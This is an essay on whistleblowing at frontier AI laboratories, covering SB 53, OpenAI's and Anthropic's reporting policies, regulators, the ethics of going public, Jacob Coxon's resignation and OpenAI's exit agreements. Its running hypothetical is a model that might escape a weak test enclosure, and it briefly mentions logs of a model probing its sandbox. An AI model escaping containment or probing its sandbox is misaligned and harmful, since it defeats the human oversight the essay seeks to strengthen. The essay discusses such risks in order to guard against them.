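California has made some of these stages compulsory. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to offer a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees, the staff whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the terms, which let these employees report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. The company must update the reporter each month on the status of its investigation and its response, and must share the reports and its responses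 with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

Under an exception, the company does not have to inform an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Read literally, the exception still allows the company to inform that person.

Monthly updates are frequent enough to show when a company is doing nothing. Quarterly reports to the directors are less satisfactory. If an engineer files a warning the day after one report, the company can lawfully wait almost three months to include it in the next, and by then the company may have finished testing the model and released it.

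The statute leaves the other stages to the company. It sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and requires neither an independent investigator nor a right of appeal. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not explain what makes a process "reasonable", so a company could apparently assign the process to its own lawyers or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which is easier if only covered employees can use the channel, because there are fewer people to suspect.

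The engineer also has to know that the channel exists. All frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or through a yearly written notice that employees acknowledge.

In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive sets time limits for companies to respond to a report. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that the law may protect someone who goes to the press after an internal report has not led to appropriate action within the required time, but the appendix does not state the time limits. It does make two promises to European staff that the main policy lacks. They can ask for a meeting with the compliance team, and OpenAI will not reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without the reporter's consent unless the law requires it.

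### OpenAI's two procedures

How OpenAI handles an engineer's report depends on how the company classifies it. If the report alleges misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it. An investigator gathers documents and conducts interviews. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the engineer gets an update within 30 days. For certain complaints, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may check on the engineer 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

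These deadlines do not apply to an "AI Safety Concern", which gets the informal check described earlier. The compliance team tells the reporter when the check is over. The policy does not specify how serious a concern must be before the team passes it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The line between the two procedures is awkward for the engineer. OpenAI treats noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but an *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If the engineer reports that the test environment falls short of the company's own standard, the report gets an informal review with no deadline. If they add that the team leader knew this and went ahead anyway, it should get an investigation. But the engineer may have no idea what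 the team leader knew. The policy is meant to encourage early, blameless warnings, yet employees get a better response if they accuse a colleague.

State law partly corrects this. If a covered employee's report meets the SB 53 test, OpenAI owes monthly updates whatever its own policy provides.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports insiders at AI companies, has examined the policy most closely. It first compared OpenAI's three-page version from 2024 with Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and with the EU directive. Its reviewers included an employment lawyer and the convenor of the international standard on whistleblowing systems. AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that it was already revising the policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment of the 13-page replacement,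 rates 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations as significantly or partly addressed.

AIWI credits OpenAI with giving the compliance team a central role, creating a separate category for AI safety and adding deadlines. The praise for the deadlines is too generous, because they cover only misconduct. AIWI also found that the policy does not commit to the monthly and quarterly updates that SB 53 requires, though it acknowledges that OpenAI may provide them in practice. OpenAI may have gone further than the law by opening its anonymous line to all staff, not just covered employees.

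The most serious remaining gap arises when Compliance decides that the right people have already considered the risk. AIWI found no appeal and no direct route to the board committee for a reporter who disagrees. The engineer can still go to a government body, but asking an outside expert for a second opinion is dangerous because OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An internal appeal would not have settled that dispute, but it would let people who think Compliance is wrong take their concern to someone else within the company.

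### What the other laboratories have published

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 and, according to its own log, updated it on 24 March 2026. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the original version. An outside firm, NAVEX, provides the software for anonymous reports. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The rule on conflicts of interest is clear, but the president is still part of management.

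Our engineer could use this channel only if the weak test environment breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other routes, an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Because the anonymous channel covers only breaches of the company's own rules, staff could no longer use it to report a failure to pause after Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026.

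AIWI reported that, as of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a private policy for its own employees only, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). xAI and Microsoft each make a short commitment on reporting in their public safety frameworks.

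A dash in the table means that the company has not settled the point in a published policy or framework, as far as the published assessments show.

| Company | What it has published | Who may report | Subjects | Who receives the report | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, revised January 2026 | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | For misconduct, a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance and others; for safety, Compliance if normal discussion fails | Yes |
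| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Yes |
| Microsoft | Commitment in its safety framework | Employees | The framework and how the company applies it | The company's existing channels for concerns | Yes |
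| xAI | Commitment in its safety framework; no public policy | xAI employees | Breaches of the framework | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | No full public policy | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | No full public policy | – | – | – | – |

Companies publish even less about how often people use these channels and what happens to those who do. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison that predates Anthropic's publication, found no outcome figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind or the French developer Mistral. Anthropic has informally shared some usage information with METR and has promised internal and external reviews of how it follows its policy. Useful figures would include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the number of reporters who later complain of retaliation. A high share of anonymous reports, for example, may be a sign that staff do not trust the company with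 their names.

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to persuade the companies to publish their policies. One company, which The Information does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

### How far to trust the ratings

Two groups have tried to score the policies, and their results look contradictory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, including "speak-up culture". On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, received 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Almost all the others received 10% or less.

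The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) scored the companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten. The average scores were 4.9 for Google, 4.8 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. In the other exercise, xAI did well and OpenAI did badly.

Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute measured different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so OpenAI lost marks because its commitment against retaliation appears in a separate reporting policy. They also say they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. Anthropic earned its 90% with specific promises, including an anonymous route to the Responsible Scaling Officer and a way to escalate complaints about that officer to the board. xAI earned its 75% by promising to protect whistleblowers who report noncompliance,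 including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. An employee deciding whether to report would learn more from the Future of Life Institute's scores, because they cover practical matters such as who may use the channel and whether those people can easily find the policy.

Those scores are now out of date. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero for the accessibility of its policy a month before Anthropic published one, and OpenAI revised its policy in January. In the institute's July 2026 index of AI companies' overall safety practices, Anthropic ranked first with a C+ and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

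None of these ratings can establish whether a company treats people well when they report concerns. Reporting may be safer at a laboratory with a vague policy and a decent compliance officer than at one with a careful 13-page policy and a vindictive head of research.

### The case for reporting internally first

The best reason to report internally first is that the company can act at once. A colleague with the right access can disconnect the test machines the same afternoon, whereas an official would first need to learn what the machines are. If there is a second barrier the engineer did not know about, colleagues can point it out. An internal report also avoids spreading details of the weakness to people who might exploit it.

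These advantages depend on whether the person who receives the report wants to fix the problem. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. It says company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower." Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the same objection to OpenAI's earlier policy, under which reports went through the lawyers who would defend the company if the reporter sued.

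OpenAI has since moved the central role from Legal to Compliance, which only partly solves the problem. Compliance officers are also employees, and AIWI could not determine how independent the team is of Legal, HR and the executives. At the end of a misconduct case, the investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to the "appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome.

Still, the company's interests often coincide with the reporter's. If a model broke out and attacked another firm, OpenAI would suffer too, so a loyal compliance officer has good reason to pass on the engineer's warning quickly. The objection is strongest when executives already know about the danger and have chosen to accept it, perhaps because of a launch date. The company then learns nothing new about the risk from the report, but it does learn which employee is unhappy about it. AIWI therefore advises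 insiders to ask how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem.

AIWI also cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission that seem to favour reporting externally. Three-quarters of successful whistleblowers to the agency in 2021 had first reported internally, but so had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases it documented. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the agency (95/75 divided by 5/25).

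The two groups are not comparable, since one consists of people whose tips succeeded and the other of people whose employers punished them. It also makes sense that internal reporters dominate the retaliation cases, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a confidential tip it never learns about. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that an internal report under one's own name carries a risk that a confidential external report largely avoids.

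A recent case at OpenAI shows how hard that risk is to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and the timing alone does not prove retaliation.

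The law can add to the risk of reporting internally. The Supreme Court ruled in its Digital Realty decision that the main federal protection for financial whistleblowers does not cover people who report only inside their company. In California, however, both SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower statute protect qualifying reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

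There is some evidence that internal reporting works for companies in general. AIWI (2025) circulated research that associates more internal reports with fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. One explanation is that people who trust a channel use it while the problems are still small. But well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little.

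Such a result is even harder to apply to AI laboratories. Fines and lawsuits are reasonable measures of fraud or harassment, where the law is settled and victims can complain. But a model's near-escape may break no law, and it leaves no one with grounds to sue. A laboratory could therefore face fewer fines and lawsuits without getting better at hearing warnings about its models.

### Ethics boards as contact points

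A company can also give the engineer a contact who does not answer to management. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire anyone who objects. They propose that the engineer could report the flaw to an ethics board, a body meant to promote the company's ethical conduct. The board could take the case to the directors' risk committee and advise the engineer to find a lawyer or even to inform a government agency or the press.

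An ethics board can sit inside the company or be a separate organisation under contract to it. Either way, the company can hold the board's members to confidentiality, which matters when the details of a flaw would help an attacker. Schuett and colleagues set three conditions: employees must trust the board, they must know that it is committed to protecting whistleblowers, and at least one member must have relevant experience. They call the role very promising but warn that a board could easily make things worse. The board usually cannot force the directors to act, so they might ignore its advice after an engineer has taken the risk of speaking up.

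An ethics board's independence makes it more trustworthy but can also lead to its collapse. Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it in 2019, amid protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An engineer with an open case before either board would have suddenly lost their contact. A company that uses an ethics board to receive safety reports therefore needs to decide in advance who takes over open cases, and who keeps the reporters' names, if the members leave.

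## Reporting to authorities, independent advisers and the public

An engineer who no longer trusts the laboratory's own channel can take a safety concern to a public authority, an independent adviser or the press. An authority may be able to make the company change its plans. An adviser can help the engineer decide what to do but cannot force the company to act. Press coverage can embarrass the company into acting, but the law gives much less protection to people who talk to journalists.

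### What makes an authority useful

For a warning to have any effect, the authority that receives it must be able to compel the company to hand over evidence and change what it is doing. The authority also needs staff who understand that evidence, a way to question the whistleblower without exposing them, and the legal right to receive trade secrets or classified material. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) add deadlines to these requirements. They cite the EU directive, which gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. They think the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act.

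The EU's AI Office has the widest powers over model developers. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market. An engineer worried about an unreleased model would have to rely on the Act's requirement that providers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. It is unclear how far this requirement covers a laboratory's private tests.

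American authorities mostly act after a breach. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but the law does not provide for an order to stop a test. New York's attorney general will have similar authority under the state's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Until then, according to Mondaq, the office can use a state data-security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. Those laws might help after a model has broken into another company, but the engineer wants to prevent the break-in.

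The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors rather than public safety. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI employees tried to get round this in a July 2024 complaint. The employees argued that a company that broke its public commitments on safety had misled its investors, which is securities fraud. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument does not help employees of a company that has made no such commitments, however dangerous its models are.

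In Britain, workers get protection more easily if they report to a "prescribed person", a body the government lists for particular subjects. In November 2025 the government's list, *Whistleblowing*, included no body for AI safety. The nearest were the Information Commissioner, for data protection; Ofcom, for online services; and the Health and Safety Executive, for risks to the public from work. According to the list's update history, the government added more bodies on 2 June 2026, including the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms (SIA, 2026). The update notice does not mention AI.

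Health and Safety Executive inspectors could help the engineer because they can order a dangerous activity to stop at once. But an inspector would first have to accept that a software test threatens people with serious injury. The AI Security Institute has the specialists to judge that, but it was not on the November list and has no regulatory power. Developers also do not tell the institute how they train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

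On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend its technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Ten days later, her office was still looking for attorneys to staff it, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Before those attorneys can judge whether a company has lied about a test, someone has to interpret the logs.

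### Confidential intake and the choice of recipient

The EU has the best intake system. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it launched at the end of November 2025, and its intended users include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can anonymously submit documents in any EU language, follow the report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox. Without the inbox, officials might have to drop an anonymous report because of one missing detail, such as which machine could reach the internet. People with no professional link to an AI company have to use a separate complaints system, which is not anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

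New York's portal also accepts anonymous reports. James publicised it in an alert to AI workers on 17 September 2026. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says any worker with relevant inside knowledge can respond. The alert did not name a company or announce an investigation. California's hotline is less reassuring because the state's Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential only during the initial review.

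Trade secrets are rarely an obstacle, since federal law exempts confidential reports of suspected violations to American officials. But a laboratory with military contracts may also hold classified information, and an engineer who pasted it into a state web portal could commit a crime, even with good intentions. The lawful recipient is usually an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and the engineer would need a lawyer to find the right one.

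An engineer can also lose protection by choosing the wrong authority. SB 53 protects reports about catastrophic risk made to California's attorney general or a federal authority. Read literally, it does not protect a covered employee in San Francisco who sends the same warning to New York, even though New York has invited such reports. California's general whistleblower statute might still apply, but only if the report revealed a violation of law.

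The table compares these bodies as recipients of the engineer's warning before any escape has happened.

| Authority | What the report must concern | AI expertise | What it could do about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A breach of the AI Act | Specialist staff | Evaluate the model and demand changes, if the Act covers the test |
| California attorney general | A catastrophic risk or a breach of law | Apparently no team solely for AI | Receive the warning, but sue under SB 53 only over a breach |
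| New York attorney general | Dangerous or illegal conduct | New unit, still recruiting in November 2026 | Little, unless the company has broken a law |
| SEC | A violation of securities law | Outside its usual field | Little, unless the company has misled investors |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | A risk to health or safety from work | No AI remit | Stop the test, if an inspector accepted that people could be seriously hurt |
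| UK AI Security Institute | No formal whistleblowing remit in November 2025 | Strong | Advise, but not compel |

### Independent advisers and privileged conversations

Few engineers could work all this out alone. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company. A lawyer could have checked that belief, which may well have been mistaken.

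AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, even inside the company. The lawyer can work out which laws apply and advise on whether an internal report is safe and how to document the problem without causing further ones. AIWI puts insiders in touch with specialist organisations and lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants towards legal defence costs.

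AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put technical questions anonymously to independent experts they help choose. The engineer might ask whether a certain kind of network isolation would hold against a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities. But insiders must leave confidential information out of their questions, and the answer may depend on details of the laboratory's network that the engineer cannot share. The service is therefore most useful for finding out whether a worry is reasonable in principle.

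Only some of these conversations are privileged, meaning a court will not normally force anyone to reveal them. In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential exchanges between the engineer and their own lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It usually covers a first consultation, even if the engineer never hires that lawyer. Privilege protects what the two say to each other but not the underlying facts, so giving a lawyer a log file does not make the file privileged. Privilege also does not cover a request for help with a crime.

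A conversation with an adviser who is not a lawyer has no such protection, unless a lawyer has engaged that person to help with the legal advice. Journalists can often refuse to name a source, but the rules vary by state and no federal statute guarantees that right.

The company's lawyers are the easiest to misjudge. They may interview the engineer in private and correctly describe the conversation as privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and repeat what the engineer said. The company can also use privilege to withhold records that the engineer needs in a retaliation case. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy to rule this out.

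### The moral argument for going public

The philosopher Richard De George, in his textbook *Business Ethics*, gave what became the standard account of when an employee may go public. On his account, it is permissible when:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to a superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the other internal routes, including the board where possible.

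Going public becomes a duty when two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

The underlying idea is that employees owe their company some loyalty, but serious harm to others can outweigh it, and nobody has a duty to ruin themselves if doing so would achieve nothing.

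The condition about harm suits a car with a dangerous fuel tank, because the defect will almost certainly kill someone once the company has sold enough cars. The engineer, however, fears an escape that may never happen. If De George's "will" means near certainty, he would permit a warning about the car but not about a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that kills thousands. It seems better to weigh both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The engineer must also have some evidence for the probability, because otherwise anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could justify going public over a tiny probability.

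De George's demand to try internal routes makes little sense when the board has already accepted the danger, or when the test will finish before the board meets. His list also leaves out public authorities. An engineer who can safely reach an official with the power to act has little reason to go to a newspaper first.

The evidence condition excuses many people who have good grounds for concern. The documents are on the company's systems, and someone who copies them may face a lawsuit. An engineer without documents could still tell an investigator exactly which logs to request, which may be more useful than a few leaked pages.

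The condition about likely effect is the least convincing. Michael Davis, another philosopher, pointed out in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that whistleblowers usually fail to prevent the harm. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and testified after the explosion killed its crew. His testimony could not save them, but he still seems to have had a duty to give it.

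Davis based the duty on complicity instead. Slightly condensed, his account requires someone to reveal what they know, to the public or to a suitable representative of it, when:

1. They learned it through their work for a legitimate organisation that they joined voluntarily.
2. They believe, with good reason and correctly, that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
3. They believe, with good reason and correctly, that their own work will contribute to the wrong if they stay silent.

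This describes many AI researchers well. An engineer who runs an evaluation, for example, helps the company claim that it has tested the model. The engineer does not have to predict whether a warning will succeed, because the aim is to stop taking part in the wrongdoing.

Resigning quietly would not end the engineer's contribution, because the company would keep using the evaluations the engineer had built. Davis's account works less well for bystanders. A technician from another team who notices that the test machines can reach the internet has contributed almost nothing to the test, so on Davis's view they have no duty of this kind to speak, even if one phone call could prevent a catastrophe. Surely they do have a duty, and it comes from the harm they could prevent, which was De George's starting point.

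Davis's requirement of wrongdoing causes another difficulty. Managers who studied the same logs and made a defensible judgement that the enclosure would hold may be dangerously mistaken without having done anything seriously wrong. Under Davis's account the engineer then has no duty to warn anyone, whereas under De George's they might.

It seems best to treat both harm and complicity as reasons to speak. Harm can give anyone a reason, and complicity gives the people who built or tested the model an additional one. Neither is automatically a reason to go to the press rather than a regulator, since a regulator can also represent the public.

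### When the law protects a public disclosure

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public about a breach of EU law in any of these situations:

1. They reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit. That is normally three months, or up to six in justified cases.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
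3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to the authority would lead to retaliation or stand little chance of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

The EU conditions are easier to satisfy than De George's list in most respects. The engineer needs reasonable grounds but no documents, does not have to expect success, and can go straight to the press in an emergency. However, an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself, and the conditions do not cover a danger that breaches no EU law.

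British law has similar exceptions. *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, a government guide, includes cases in which the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing, and cases of an "exceptionally serious" failure. Another exception applies if no prescribed person covers the subject and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would destroy or conceal the evidence. The lack of a listed body for AI safety could therefore make it easier to go public lawfully, although a company might argue that the Health and Safety Executive's remit was wide enough to cover it.

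Ganz and Koch advise American legislators against protecting public disclosure, arguing that this would be "unprecedented in the US". That is nearly true for private companies, but federal employees already have such protection for many disclosures. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to cut marshals from overnight missions.

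The advice from Wilson and colleagues may still be politically sound. They support the federal bill on AI whistleblowers, and opponents could easily attack a bill that protected leaks to newspapers. They also want to keep trade secrets away from the public. But without protection for going to the press, an American engineer whose report goes unanswered has no other protected option except to try another official.

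### A regulator that does not answer

Suppose the engineer reports to an authority, receives an acknowledgement and then hears nothing. In Europe, public disclosure of a breach becomes lawful after about three months, but the test may last only a few days. To disclose it sooner, the engineer would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger and show reasonable grounds for thinking that this test, rather than AI development in general, was the emergency. In California, the silence doesn't change the engineer's legal position, because SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to reply.

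American agencies can be very slow. Wilson and colleagues report that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took nearly four years to investigate a complaint linked to the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. That complaint concerned retaliation rather than an urgent hazard, so officials might respond differently to a model about to escape. Still, the delay shows why an engineer might not want to depend on a single agency.

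Officials' silence can also mean that they are investigating and cannot discuss it, or even that they are combining several reports. At Boeing, according to Wilson and colleagues, each whistleblower had seen safety hazards without knowing about the other whistleblowers, so none could present the whole story. An authority that receives all the reports can connect them, but a newspaper story could warn the company before the authority has done so.

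It would be sensible for the engineer to tell the authority the test's start date, ask whether anyone has opened a case, and try a second authority before that date. If these steps fail and the danger is close, the moral case for going public is strong, whatever the local law. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but who would have preferred a more structured channel if one had existed.

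### Evidence that would help someone cause harm

Suppose a biologist on a laboratory's safety team finds that an unreleased model gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, and managers decide to release the model behind a weak filter. The test transcript would convince any impartial expert, but it also contains the instructions. Publishing it to meet De George's standard of evidence might cause the harm the biologist wanted to prevent.

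The biologist could say publicly that a test had revealed a severe danger, when managers learned of it and what they decided, but show the transcript only to officials entitled to see it. Wilson and colleagues similarly note that the results of a safety process may not be a trade secret even where the process is. The EU directive shields people from liability only for information that they reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach, and the instructions in the transcript would rarely be necessary.

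The company can deny a bare claim, and the public cannot check it. The claim may also help an attacker by revealing which model to try. This risk is small while the model is unreleased, but if it is already on sale, the biologist has a strong reason to wait until the company or an authority has had a chance to fix the problem. An independent expert with lawful access could help with proof by examining the transcript and vouching publicly for how serious it is. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with similar restraint, keeping much of its research private and sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. The public then has to trust a small group of people, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

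Companies can misuse this objection by calling an embarrassing result too dangerous to discuss. The objection is a good reason not to publish instructions for causing harm, and sometimes a reason to delay a public statement, but it does not justify keeping the result from an authority that can store it safely.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Coxon left two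 months before his shares would have started to vest.

He released no documents with the posts and did not accuse either company of a specific breach. Mint reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he also told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction.

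A warning this general would fail most of the legal tests. It identifies no breach of EU law, and SB 53 covers only reports of a specific danger made to someone other than the public. Coxon also needed protection less than an employee who stays, because he had already given up his job and his shares, and an opinion about where the industry is heading need not reveal any company's secrets.

De George's conditions give a mixed result. The harm Coxon described could hardly be more serious, but its probability is in dispute. Reporting it internally would have told his superiors little. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher there, also backed the warning, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. Their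 replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at the company believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because colleagues who share information and assumptions can also share mistakes.

The warning quickly reached politicians. WPDH's *Warning That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’ Prompts Response From New York* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called for strong national standards. She had signed the RAISE Act the year before. On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI rules. President Trump, by contrast, called fears about AI a "hoax" and signed an agreement that largely leaves the companies to police themselves, according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council as Local Governments Take Up* (2026).

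Davis's account fits Coxon better than De George's, since pretraining directly produces the capabilities Coxon fears. On Davis's account, whether Coxon had a duty to speak depends on whether joining the race is a serious wrong. Coxon says people at Anthropic believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must try to get there first despite the risk. He calls this a "hubristic gamble". If he is right, his own work contributed to a wrong and he owed the public a warning. If Anthropic is right, the company was doing the least bad thing available, and Coxon was free to disagree in public but had no duty to do so on Davis's account.

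His posts gave a regulator almost nothing to investigate because they identified no test, document or decision. Nine days after his resignation, New York's attorney general issued an alert asking for the inside information that the posts lacked about how particular companies were developing their products.

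## Confidentiality agreements and what they cannot forbid

An employee who wants to give inside information to an authority first has to work out what they have promised not to say. They may have signed several agreements over time, with different restrictions.

### Five restrictions and how they silence people

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids someone from sharing the company's confidential information. Employees usually sign one when they join, and it still applies after they leave. If an engineer has logs of a model testing the limits of its sandbox, the NDA prevents them from showing the logs to a friend at another laboratory, though not from calling the company reckless.

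A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Companies often ask for one when someone leaves, so it mainly silences people who have just left and would otherwise be free to speak.

An equity condition makes a person's shares depend on signing or obeying one of the other terms. It can make refusal cost more than most people could bear, even though it forbids nothing itself.

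Some agreements require employees to notify the company, or get its permission, before they speak to an authority. An employee can still report in theory, but not confidentially, because the company learns who is about to complain before any official does.

Compulsory arbitration doesn't forbid an engineer from reporting a safety concern, but it sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If the engineer contests a punishment for reporting, the hearing is closed to the public, and colleagues may never learn what the evidence showed.

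### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed in an online comment that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity that news outlets valued at $1.7 to $2 million and that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

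Six days later the news site Vox revealed the terms. Willison (2024) quotes its report that the exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it, since people who signed could not warn those who came after them.

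Vox's second investigation described how OpenAI got people to sign. A separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. In two cases the documents expired after only seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one man declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional chances to sell shares in a private company. If he could never sell his shares, they would be worth little to him, even if OpenAI never cancelled them.

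Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But Vox found his signature on the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. These let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could take part in equity sales. The signature proves that he approved the documents, but he may not have read or remembered those clauses. In a court declaration described by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the published evidence does not establish whether his accusation is true.

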